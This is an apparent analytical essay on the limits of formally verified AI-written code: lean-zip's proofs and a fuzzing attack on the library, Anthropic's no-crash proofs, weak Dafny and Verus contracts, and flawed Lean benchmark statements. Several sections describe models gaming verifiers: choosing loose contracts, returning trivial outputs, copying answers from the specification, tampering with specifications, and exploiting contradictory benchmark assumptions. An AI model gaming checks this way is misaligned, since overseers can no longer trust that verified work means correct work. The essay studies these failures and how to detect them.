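The README of kim-em's *lean-zip* describes the package as Lean bindings for the C libraries zlib and Zstandard, and its examples call `Zlib.compress`. The theorem is about a different function, `ZlibEncode.compress`. Someone who copies the README's example therefore appears to run the original C code, which the theorem doesn't cover.

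zlib's test suite is some protection against a private format. De Moura says that passing it confirmed "behavioral equivalence", which is too strong, since it showed agreement only on the inputs in the suite. The agents also proved the round trip for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, but those theorems have the same blind spots. Kiran Gopinathan, who later attacked the library, also mentions proofs about Huffman coding (the step that gives common symbols shorter codes) and the CRC32 checksum. Neither writer describes a theorem that compares lean-zip with a separate formal definition of the DEFLATE format.

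Senjak wrote such a definition in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Any DEFLATE program could be compared with it. Senjak acknowledges that nobody can verify the definition itself, and therefore tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a standard collection of files for comparing compressors. A later project, *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), took a similar approach to parts of another decompressor. Over 1,595 sessions, AI agents proved 22 theorems about the C code. These establish that the code is memory-safe and that it agrees with a mathematical model of it whenever it finishes. Humans controlled the models and specifications. The work also exposed undefined behaviour (an operation to which the C standard gives no meaning) in the code that handles an empty input.

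### Gopinathan's experiment

In April 2026 Gopinathan tried to break lean-zip by fuzzing it, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. The results were published as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed all theorems, specifications and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the fuzzing would not learn that the code had proofs and give up early. Gopinathan also removed the links to the C version of zlib, which left only Lean code. That code included a parser for ZIP archives that had never had any theorems, although Gopinathan expected any bug in the remaining code to be an error in verified code.

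A Claude agent then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They tested ZIP, tar and tar.gz extraction, gzip and raw DEFLATE decompression, and compression. The agent built versions of the program with checks for illegal memory accesses, and wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. The fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs and found four inputs that crashed the program, but no memory faults in lean-zip's own code.

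The clean result is better evidence of Lean's memory safety than of the round-trip theorem. Lean programs ordinarily can't read or write past the end of an array, whether or not anyone has proved theorems about what they compute. The archive parser, which had no proofs, had no buffer overflow of its own either. Claude, unaware of the proofs, called the code one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed and credited Lean's type system. zlib, the C original, has no such protection. Its home page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, credits a company called Theorem with finding that one function could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

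Both bugs Gopinathan reported start from the compressed size of an entry, which is listed in a ZIP file's header. The archive parser passes this number to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the actual size of the file. If a 156-byte file lists a compressed size of several exabytes, Lean tries to reserve that much memory and the program crashes. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first.

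If the number is the largest that 64 bits can hold, the result is worse. Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, adds 24 bytes for a header before it reserves memory:

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) = 2^{64} + 23$$

The sum wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then lets the file reader write up to $2^{64}-1$ bytes there, so data from the file overruns the buffer. Gopinathan reproduced the overflow in a five-line Lean program that doesn't use lean-zip. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

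Gopinathan classifies the crash as a missing specification and the overflow as a fault in the trusted base. The overflow belongs there because every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works. The crash fits its category a little less neatly. Lean's logic does not model running out of memory, so a theorem that the parser extracts every valid archive correctly would not have ruled it out. Someone would have had to think of requiring that the parser never request more bytes than the file contains. Meeting that requirement would also have stopped lean-zip from triggering the overflow in the runtime.

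The README lists other weaknesses that the round-trip theorem doesn't cover. The streaming functions, for data too large to hold in memory, have no output limit, so the caller has to count the bytes to stop a zip bomb. During extraction, a local attacker could replace a newly created folder with a link to another location before lean-zip writes a file into it.

Several readers objected to Gopinathan's title because it suggests a faulty proof, but both bugs were in code that nobody had proved anything about. One compared it to blaming a Java program for a bug in Java's runtime. Others replied that users run the whole program and don't care which layer an attacker exploits. The objectors are right about the theorem, which is still true. A bug in Lean's kernel, by contrast, could have led Lean to accept a false theorem. But according to the slides on Lean's website, the AI "proved the code correct",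 which readers could easily take to mean the whole library.

Gopinathan's conclusion is milder than the post's title. Gopinathan describes the absence of memory faults as the remarkable result, and calls verification "only as strong as the questions you think to ask" and the foundations it rests on.

### The same pattern in CompCert

Gopinathan compares the result with a 2011 study of C compilers by Xuejun Yang and colleagues. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, which the researchers compiled with several compilers. If the compiled versions give different results, at least one compiler is wrong. They tested CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. According to Gopinathan, Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, but did find some in its unverified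 front end, which reads the C source.

Csmith tested the proofs harder than the lean-zip fuzzers did, because it compares outputs and so can catch a compiler that silently produces the wrong program. Gopinathan reports only crashes and memory faults, so a decompressor that returned the wrong text without crashing could have passed all 105 million runs. A Csmith-style test for lean-zip would decompress the same files with lean-zip and the C library and compare the results. It would also test lean-zip on the many valid files that the round-trip theorem doesn't cover.

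### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, which specialises in program verification, pursued a narrower property on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

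OSS-Fuzz already had small test programs for these libraries, each of which takes some bytes and feeds them to a library. Claude turned these into specifications. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Claude proved this for 239 test programs, and Rocq checked the proofs. Roughly, for each test program $T$, the theorem is

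$$\forall x:\ \mathrm{size}(x) < 64\ \mathrm{MB} \ \Rightarrow\ T(x)\ \text{exits normally.}$$

The number of inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. РБК-Україна's Ukrainian news report *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software") mentions a bug in an image decoder that appears only with nearly 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers would be unlikely to find it because they usually work with small files, which are faster to process.

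This kind of property is easier to state correctly because it doesn't depend on what the library is for. The same statement works for an image decoder and an XML parser, so the researchers can examine it once and reuse it 239 times. The formal statement is also unlikely to differ much from the intent, since hardly anyone wants a program to write outside its own memory. Specifying what an image decoder should do is harder, because somebody has to formalise the image format, including the parts its standard leaves vague.

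Another Anthropic experiment suggests that finding the right rule takes a lot of work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow without necessarily crashing. Claude Mythos 5 wrote informal correctness proofs and looked for the places where they failed. It found eight bugs when it had to work out the rules from the source code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. Reviewing the code without proofs found 11 bugs without the rules and 20 with them, while fuzzing found none without the rules and one with them. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of stating rules, because a supplied rule also shows the model where to look. But it fits the argument in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) by Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification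 company, that specification and modelling become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce.

A no-crash theorem is easy to state correctly but weak. The table shows how four faulty compression libraries would fare under three kinds of check.

| Faulty library | Round-trip theorem | Tests on files from the C library | No-crash proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input unchanged in both directions | Accepts | Reject | Accepts |
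| Misreads a DEFLATE feature that its own compressor never uses | Accepts | Reject, if a file uses the feature | Accepts |
| Runs out of memory on a hostile file | Accepts | Accept, unless they include such a file | Rejects |
| Always returns an empty result | Rejects | Reject | Accepts |

Assertions can strengthen the no-crash property. If a test program compresses its input, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, a proof that no assertion fails is also a proof that decompression recovers the input.

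The project also stated the limits of its claims. According to EconoTimes, the guarantees hold "for inputs under 64 MB within a modeled RISC-V and Linux environment". The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor. According to РБК-Україна, they cover only single-threaded programs that are statically linked, meaning that the program file contains all the library code it uses. Anthropic also stressed that verified software can still have bugs, because each guarantee covers only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions.

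Unlike the lean-zip proofs, proofs about machine code don't depend on the compiler being correct. A statically linked program also contains its own runtime, so the theorem would cover an overflow like the one in Lean's runtime, if a test program could trigger it. The proofs still depend on, among other things, Rocq, the models of the processor and of Linux, and the translation of each test program into a specification.

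When Claude found a bug, it sometimes patched the library and then proved the patched version safe. The no-crash proof would be too weak as the only reward for such patches, because a library that rejects every file doesn't crash either. The library's ordinary tests would catch a patch like that, since they check that valid files still open.

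## Specifications written by language models in Dafny and Verus

Anthropic's no-crash project started from existing test programs, and Cryspen's experts wrote libcrux's faulty specification from a published standard. People who ask a language model for verified code often describe the task in English, without tests or a standard, and the model writes the program, the specification and the proof. If the model misreads the request, the same mistake can end up in both the program and the specification, and no proof will reveal it. Loose specifications are also easier to prove than tight ones, so a model that is rewarded whenever its code verifies will tend to shift towards loose ones.

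### Contracts and automatic proof

Much of this work uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Amazon Web Services used it to rebuild its authorization engine, which handles a billion calls a second, according to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*. Verus adds a similar verifier to Rust.

In both languages, a function's specification is a contract. The precondition, marked `requires`, states which inputs the function accepts. The postcondition, marked `ensures`, states what it guarantees about the result. The verifier turns the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. If Z3 can't find a proof, the programmer adds hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. If a function has no postcondition, Dafny still proves that it finishes and never reads outside an array, but it proves nothing about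 the result.

Here is a Dafny function that returns the larger of two natural numbers:

```
method Max(a: nat, b: nat) returns (m: nat)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The program is correct, and Dafny accepts it. Dafny also accepts it with the body changed to `m := a + b;`, because natural numbers are never negative and the sum is therefore at least as large as both `a` and `b`. For 3 and 5, the new program returns 8.

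Adding the line `ensures m == a || m == b` fixes the contract and rules out 8, which is neither 3 nor 5. The result must now be one of the two numbers and no smaller than the other, so every input has only one possible answer. The new line alone would not be enough, since a program that returns the smaller number satisfies it.

### Changing the program to test the specification

Mutation testing automates changes like replacing the correct program with the one that returns a+b. A tool makes small changes to a verified program, then reruns the verifier with the same contract. If a changed program, called a mutant, still verifies, the contract may be weak. *MutDafny* (2025) does this for Dafny. Five mutants of `Max` would give the following results.

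| Change to the program | "At least a and at least b" | The same, plus "equal to a or b" |
|---|---|---|
| `a >= b` becomes `a > b` | Verifies | Verifies |
| `a >= b` becomes `a < b` | Fails | Fails |
| The first branch returns a+1 | Verifies | Fails |
| The whole body returns a+b | Verifies | Fails |
| The whole body returns 0 | Fails | Fails |

The first mutant survives both contracts because it behaves the same as the original. When a equals b, both branches return the same number. A surviving mutant therefore only suggests that a contract is weak until somebody finds an input on which the two programs differ. The last mutant fails even the weak contract, so a tool that tried only mutants this obvious would have missed the weakness.

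Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, turn such hints into evidence that anyone can check. Let $Q(x,y)$ mean that the postcondition accepts output $y$ for input $x$. The set of outputs that the specification $S$ allows for $x$ is

$$A_S(x) = \{\, y : Q(x, y) \,\}.$$

A specification is strong if this set has exactly one member for every input that the precondition allows. It is weak if the set has more than one member for some allowed input, and vacuous if the precondition allows no input.

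To prove that a contract is weak, DafnyCert looks for a mutant that verifies and an input on which the mutant's output differs from the original's. To prove that a contract is strong, it writes a small program that calls the function twice on the same input and asks Dafny to prove the results equal. This works because Dafny reasons about a call using only the called function's contract, not its code. The proof fails with the first contract for `Max`, which allows both 5 and 8 as results for 3 and 5. It should succeed with the second contract.

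A strong specification can still be wrong. For example, libcrux's decompression formula allowed exactly one output for each input, but the formula was faulty. A weak specification isn't always a mistake, either. If a user doesn't care which of two invoices with the same date comes first, a good specification allows both orders.

### How many accepted specifications hold up

Silva and colleagues ran DafnyCert on 3,910 verified functions from two public collections and completed the certificates it could not find by itself. They certified 3,323 of the specifications (85%) as weak. That share overstates how often models fail, because for one collection a language model had been asked to write both a weak and a strong specification of each problem. In that collection's single-function files labeled "strong", which give a fairer figure, 252 of 359 specifications (70%) were weak.

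One of the 252 belongs to a function that should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. DafnyCert replaced the body with `result := 0`, and Dafny verified that too.

In a sample of 431 weak specifications, replacing the program's whole body with default values, such as zero, exposed the weakness in 69%. Most of the weak specifications therefore accept a program that ignores its input.

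In the other collection, language models wrote the programs and people judged whether each specification captured the task. These human labels were much more accurate than the model-generated ones, but DafnyCert still contradicted 19 of the 185 "strong" labels, about one in ten.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did a similar study for Verus in *VerusEval*. They collected 13,716 attempts at 762 tasks from five language models in four set-ups, and Verus accepted about half. They checked 7,081 accepted attempts in three ways. They looked for provably trivial contracts, where no input satisfies the precondition or every output satisfies the postcondition. They also ran the contracts on concrete correct and incorrect cases, and tried to prove each one equivalent to a reference contract for its task.

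Only 42.3% passed all three. But the equivalence check flags a contract whenever Verus fails to find a proof, and a failed proof doesn't show that two contracts differ. For more than half of the flagged attempts, the failed proof was the only evidence of a fault. About 1,700, or 24% of the accepted attempts, had a concrete counterexample or a proof of triviality. Only 104 contracts were trivial. The typical fault is a missing clause, which is harder to notice. For a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, one model's contract required the right length but, like the first contract for `Max`, didn't require the result to come from the input. Given [1,2] and [3], it allows [9].

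The reference contracts had this fault too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious ones and found likely defects in 36. One of these, for the minimum of an array, did not require the result to be an element of the array. All eleven accepted attempts at that task, from five models, did require it, and the equivalence check had failed all of them. After the researchers repaired the reference, ten of the eleven matched it.

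Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" rate combines three different measures. The weakest is whether the verifier accepts the program. The next is whether the contract is tied to the given specification, which they test by checking that some postcondition mentions a function or predicate defined there. The last is whether the specification captures what the user asked for.

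They applied the measures to a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. The model made ten attempts at each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones had a postcondition tied to the specification. On two harder collections, that share was 2.7% and 2.3%.

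The 1.9% needs careful reading, because a complete postcondition written out in full, like the two lines for `Max`, would also fail this test. The more telling number is that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Vempaty and colleagues think the prompt is a likely cause, since its example had none either. The example used test cases instead, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The programs themselves were mostly fine, with 92.6% of all attempts passing HumanEval's basic tests, but Dafny's acceptance was not evidence of that.

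Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose contract isn't tied to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, it produced 1,080 and 1,545 fully verified programs, of which 11.5% and 14.8% failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation of Dafny into Rust. The team also directly checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs in the second set that had verified and passed the hidden tests. They compared the preconditions with reference versions and ran the postconditions as code on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 programs, or 41%, had specifications that passed these checks. The other 781 seemed to work, but their proofs established something other than what the task required.

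### What human specialists left out

People who write specifications by hand make the same kind of mistake. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined six real verified systems written in Dafny and found ten specification bugs, at least one in each system. One of the systems was an Amazon encryption library. The contracts for its main encryption and decryption functions were so loose that a function could return a single zero byte for every input and still verify.

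A very simple check found half of the bugs. Without running the verifier, it looks for contracts whose postconditions ignore some of the input or output. One contract, in a program for solving logic puzzles, didn't mention the input at all. Goldweber and colleagues also mutate the specification instead of the program. If the existing program still verifies against a stricter specification, the developer can decide whether the original should have allowed what the stricter version rules out. The researchers confirm a suspected bug with a small proof that the specification accepts a particular wrong output, such as [42,500] as the sorted version of [42,1,500].

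Some specifications omit requirements about how a system behaves over time. IronFleet is a verified system in which several servers keep identical copies of some data. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so its code detects and discards duplicate requests. Silva and colleagues recount that its specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. When researchers disabled the detection with a small patch, Dafny still verified the code. In a bank built on the patched version, a customer's single withdrawal could go through twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap, and they added a comment documenting it in the code.

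The specification of the Diem Payment Network, part of a digital currency project started by Facebook, had a similar gap. Each account keeps a counter that must go up by one with every transaction, so that nobody can resubmit an old payment. In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu changed the program to add 0 instead of 1, and the program still passed verification.

Their tool, FAST, also helps distinguish mistakes from behaviour the specification deliberately leaves open. It runs each surviving mutant through the project's ordinary tests. If a test fails, somebody on the project evidently cared about the behaviour the mutant changed. A Diem test checked the counter, so the gap was clearly a mistake. Ji and Xu confirmed 13 such gaps in Diem. In s2n, Amazon's software for encrypted internet connections, 348 mutants survived, and 21 of the 22 they examined by hand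 pointed to real gaps. Specialists with years of training wrote both specifications.

These studies count gaps in a few selected systems, so we can't use them to judge whether people or models write better specifications. They do show why gaps in specifications written by people often go unnoticed for years. The programmers behind IronFleet and Diem knew what they wanted and wrote code that did it, so a weak specification would matter only if someone later broke the code.

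### When the reward is "verifies"

Training removes that protection because it reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose a model must write both the program and the contract for `Max`-like tasks, and the reward is 1 if Dafny accepts the result and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight answers, four have a loose contract and all verify. The other four have a tight contract, and only one verifies. Under the GRPO formula from the first section, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each rejected one about −1.29. The advantages sum to about +3.1 for the loose answers and −3.1 for the tight ones, even though the tight answer that verified was the best of the eight.

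Having someone else write the specification in advance, so that the model writes only the code, is not enough if the specification is weak. Tan (2026) shows this in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks derived from a collection of programming problems. Its average reward on tasks held back from training rose from 0.022 to 0.581, partly because code that compiled but failed verification also earned some credit.

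Tan then read some of the answers. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0. The ladder contract had the same flaw, but this time the model's own answer revealed it without a researcher looking for it. In another task, the specification defined a function that computed the remaining area of a farm, and the model's program just called it. That answer is correct but useless for training, because the model learns to copy from the specification instead of working out a solution.

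Tan responded by having Claude Opus 4.5 score 2,334 tasks for difficulty, for how faithful the specification was to the English description, and for how much of the answer it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks passed. A new run on these peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Tan considers the lower scores a more accurate measure of ability.

In the last experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's error messages in between. Success earned 1 point on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, and less after that. An answer that altered the specification or told Dafny to skip a proof lost half a point. The share of held-out tasks that the model solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. (The thesis's abstract gives the starting figure as 9.7%, but that was the smaller model's final score in the previous run.) The penalty discourages tampering, and the filter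 removes many bad tasks, but a language model judged which tasks were sound.

The model must also leave a specification it is given unchanged. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models 303 C functions with a description of the intended behaviour. The models kept the meaning of the preconditions and postconditions in 92% of cases, but only 31.4% of the functions verified. So when the intended behaviour comes from outside, most failures show up as failed proofs, but the 8% of cases where the meaning changed are still too many for a training run to ignore. DafnyCert's validator avoids the problem by comparing everything outside the regions the model may edit byte by byte with the original, and by rejecting commands that make Dafny accept a claim without proof.

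Strength checks could replace some of the guesswork in filtering, and they should catch tasks like Cowbell Packing. DafnyCert needed 58 hours of computing for its 3,910 functions. At that rate, checking Tan's 2,334 tasks once, before training, would take about 35 hours, provided each came with a working solution.

But a strength check would be a poor reward for a model that writes its own specifications. The model could put its program into the specification:

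```
function Answer(a: nat, b: nat): nat { a + b }

method Max(a: nat, b: nat) returns (m: nat)
  ensures m == Answer(a, b)
{ m := a + b; }
```

Dafny accepts this program, and its contract is strong because it allows exactly one output. If `Answer` is in the specification file, the contract is also tied to the specification. A maximum function that returns 8 for 3 and 5 would pass every automatic check so far.

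A test whose expected answer comes from outside the model would catch it, because this contract rejects 5, the right answer. Tests can still miss a specification that is too weak. Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened 415 postconditions, and their test cases exposed 334 of them. The rest escaped mostly because the suite had no wrong output that broke only the missing clause. For `Max` with inputs 3 and 5, a good suite includes the wrong answers 8, which breaks only "equal to a or b", and 3, which breaks only "at least b".

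### Cheap proofs and the question of intent

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification mainstream by reducing the work that proofs take. For example, the proof for the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. Once a model can do that work, Kleppmann argued, the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. He still saw this as progress, because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. He thought AI could also help with specifications, and he called the danger of losing something in translation "a manageable risk".

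A year later, the first half of the prediction looks right. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs that code won't crash, which would have been unthinkable for people to write. The second half depends on who checks the specification, since the verifier doesn't. The studies of Dafny and Verus found serious gaps in a large share of the specifications that the verifier had passed.

In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) accepts that no algorithm can check a specification against what the user intended, and instead tests specifications on examples. For a given input, the verifier checks whether the specification accepts the right output and rejects wrong ones.

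Examples also let people who can't read Dafny help check a specification. Few users could spot the missing clause in `m >= a && m >= b`, but anyone can answer "for 3 and 5, may the result be 8?" This makes Kleppmann's risk more manageable for functions with simple outputs. The risk is harder to manage when a program changes many things at once. Four of the ten bugs that Goldweber and colleagues found were in functions with large, structured outputs, where the postconditions constrained some fields but not others. The Diem counter was stored in the account and was never part of a function's result. An example would have exposed these gaps only if it had included the unconstrained fields and the counter.

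## Lean problem sets used to score and train theorem provers

A competition problem leaves much less open than a one- or two-sentence request for a program might, because its writers want all contestants to understand it the same way. Researchers have translated thousands of these problems, along with textbook exercises, into Lean to train and score theorem provers, which here means AI models that write formal proofs. The best-known set, miniF2F, has 488 problems, many from school competitions. ProofNet has 371 from undergraduate textbooks. A prover's score is the share of problems for which Lean accepts its proof.

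Here is miniF2F's version of a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in current Lean notation:

```
theorem imo_1983_p6 (a b c : ℝ)
    (h₀ : 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c)
    (h₁ : c < a + b) (h₂ : b < a + c) (h₃ : a < b + c) :
    0 ≤ a^2*b*(a-b) + b^2*c*(b-c) + c^2*a*(c-a) := by
  sorry
```

The letters stand for real numbers, and the assumptions `h₀` to `h₃` make them the side lengths of a triangle. The line after them is the claim. The prover replaces `sorry` with a proof, and the problem counts as solved if the kernel confirms that the proof derives the claim from the assumptions.

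The olympiad also asked contestants to determine when equality occurs, which is exactly when the triangle is equilateral. The Lean statement omits that part, so a prover gets full credit for an answer that would have lost a contestant marks. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) uses it as an example of an incomplete translation. A later version from the company Harmonic adds the claim that the expression is zero exactly when a = b = c.

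Many competition problems ask for an answer rather than a proof, but a theorem needs a claim, so translators often write the answer into it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, give an algebra exercise that asks for the order of each element in a group of twelve. GPT-5's Lean version lists all twelve answers and leaves the prover to confirm them. Another IMO problem, from 1981, defines a function and asks for the value of f(4, 1981). miniF2F asks only for a proof of the rule

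$$f(4, y+1) = 2^{f(4,y)+3} - 3.$$

A contestant could use this rule to work out that the answer is a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3, but that value does not appear in the Lean theorem.

### Lean's arithmetic

Lean accepts these three lines:

```
example : 2 - 3 = 0 := rfl
example : 5 / 0 = 0 := rfl
example : 12^3 - (10^3 + 9^3) = 0 := rfl
```

Oliver Nash posted the last example on Lean's discussion forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023). In ordinary arithmetic, 1728 − 1729 is −1, but in Lean it is 0 because Lean treats numbers as natural numbers unless another type is specified. According to Lean's reference manual, natural numbers start at zero, subtraction stops at zero, and dividing by zero returns zero. Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, has similar conventions. Its square root of −1 is 0 in the real numbers, and its inverse of a matrix that has no inverse is the zero matrix.

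These conventions save work. When Weng (2023), a newcomer, asked on the forum why 0 − 1 = 0 was true, Henrik Böving replied that the alternative was to require a proof at every subtraction that the result makes sense. That would be tedious, since most uses are already fine. The conventions don't make the logic contradictory, because theorems include the conditions they need. For instance, the rule that (a/b) · b = a requires b to be non-zero.

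A translator can copy a textbook formula into Lean without noticing that its meaning has changed. FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems, includes one about two sets of numbers. M contains every number of the form a² + 1, and N every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Setting b = a + 2 gives a² + 1, so N contains all of M. N also contains 1 (from b = 2), which M doesn't, so the correct answer is that M is a proper subset of N.

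The Lean version uses natural numbers, where a subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0. So b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the formula returns 5 each time. For b = 5 and 6 it gives the correct values, 10 and 17. Lean's N is therefore {5, 10, 17, …}, while M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. This makes N a subset of M, so the claim that M is a subset of N is false and no prover can prove it.

Counting zero as a natural number can instead make a problem far too easy. In another FormalMath problem, the terms $a_d$ of a sequence, taken over all divisors d of n, add up to $2^n$ for every positive n, and the task is to prove that n divides $a_n$. In Lean the assumption covers every natural number, including 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum for n = 0 is 0, but $2^0$ is 1. The assumption therefore implies 0 = 1, and a prover can finish in a few lines without proving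 anything about the sequence.

### Missing and contradictory assumptions

Exercise 3.8 in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook is about a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V to another space W. It asks for a subspace U of V that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero), and that T maps onto the whole range of T. ProofNet's Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". The result still holds, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it may fail. One can extend a basis of the null space to a basis of V and let U be the span of the added vectors. This also works in infinite dimensions if we accept the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean theorem is therefore more general than the exercise, and a proof of it also solves the exercise.

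One problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, became false when translated into Lean because an assumption was missing. The original problem gives 997 points in a plane, colours the midpoint between every two of them red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. The Lean version did not require the points to be different, and if all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint. It also counted each point as its own midpoint, which makes the task slightly easier when the points are different. For 997 evenly spaced points on a line, there are exactly 1,991 midpoints, but the Lean version counts 1,993. A later version fixed both errors.

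A Lean version can also omit a condition from the claim itself. One exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the highest power of p that divides the group's size.) A student would choose p = 13 and use Sylow's theorems. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312, so a prover can choose p = 1 and use the subgroup that contains only the identity element.

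CombiBench also had a problem with contradictory assumptions, which came from the 2011 IMO shortlist. It concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with a smallest period N, where N is greater than $2^n$. Contestants must prove that at least n finite words have a certain property. The translator expressed "smallest period" by assuming that no smaller number is a period:

```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
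```

The smaller numbers include 0. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so Lean counts 0 as a period of every word. The assumption contradicts this and is therefore never true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives "false" from this contradiction and concludes the theorem without any combinatorics. The kernel correctly accepted the proof. Adding the condition 0 < N' is enough to fix the statement, which CombiBench has since corrected.

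### What the automatic detectors found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote twelve detectors as Lean programs and ran them on five problem sets: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and DeepSeek's ProverBench. Other groups had copied, corrected or split some of these, which made 13 variants with 10,318 statements in all. The arithmetic detectors look for a risky operation, try to prove from the statement's own assumptions that it is safe, and report a warning if they can't.

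| Detector | What it looks for | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | Small values for which the assumptions hold and the claim fails | 79 |
| Axiom | Problems declared as axioms instead of theorems to prove | 199 |
| Division by zero | A divisor that might be zero | 1,518 |
| Natural subtraction | x − y in the natural numbers where y might be larger than x | 796 |
| Integer division | Divisions that lose the remainder, such as 1/4 = 0 | 538 |
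| Function domains | Square roots, logarithms and inverses of values that may be out of range | 540 |

Another detector tries to prove that the assumptions contradict each other, which would have caught the CombiBench period problem. The rest look for mistakes such as an unused variable, or a range that starts at 0 where the problem probably starts at 1.

The detectors produced 4,833 warnings, and Lean certified the defect in 398 of them (399 in one sentence of the paper). These figures count warnings rather than bad problems, and one statement can trigger several warnings. Benchmark variants also overlap. For example, two releases of miniF2F contain the same statements and contribute 74 warnings each. A warning means only that a detector found no proof of safety. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 were real.

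Half of the 398 certified defects are ProverBench problems declared as axioms. These 199 statements may be true, but a prover could solve each problem by citing the axiom itself. Leaving `sorry` in a problem file creates a similar risk, because other code can then use the unproved statement as a theorem. The audit recommends a newer Lean command, `proof_wanted`, which records a statement without letting other code use it. In FormalMath, which has no such axioms, the detectors certified 141 defects in 5,560 statements.

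Detectors of this kind don't flag the missing second question in the IMO inequality, because nothing in the Lean text is suspicious. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore also gave language models the English and Lean versions of 92 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the known errors, but only 30% of its flags were correct, so a person still has to check them.

Correcting the statements moved scores both ways. The team took 20 problems with certified defects, all unprovable as written, and repaired them by hand. Two provers had solved none of them. After the repair, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. On ProofNet, where a corrected version had restored conditions that made the problems harder, pass rates fell. A problem set can contain both kinds of defect, so an overall score may look about right because the errors partly cancel out. (A flaw in older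 versions of Lean, which let at least three DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs count as complete when they weren't, is a separate matter from faulty statements.)

Defects can also spread from one set to another. For *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort translation errors into 28 types, using examples they made by adding mistakes to correct translations. They left out miniF2F and ProofNet because earlier studies had found so many mismatches there, but used FormalMath, ProverBench and CombiBench as sources of correct translations, and the audit certified defects in all three.

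### miniF2F before and after correction

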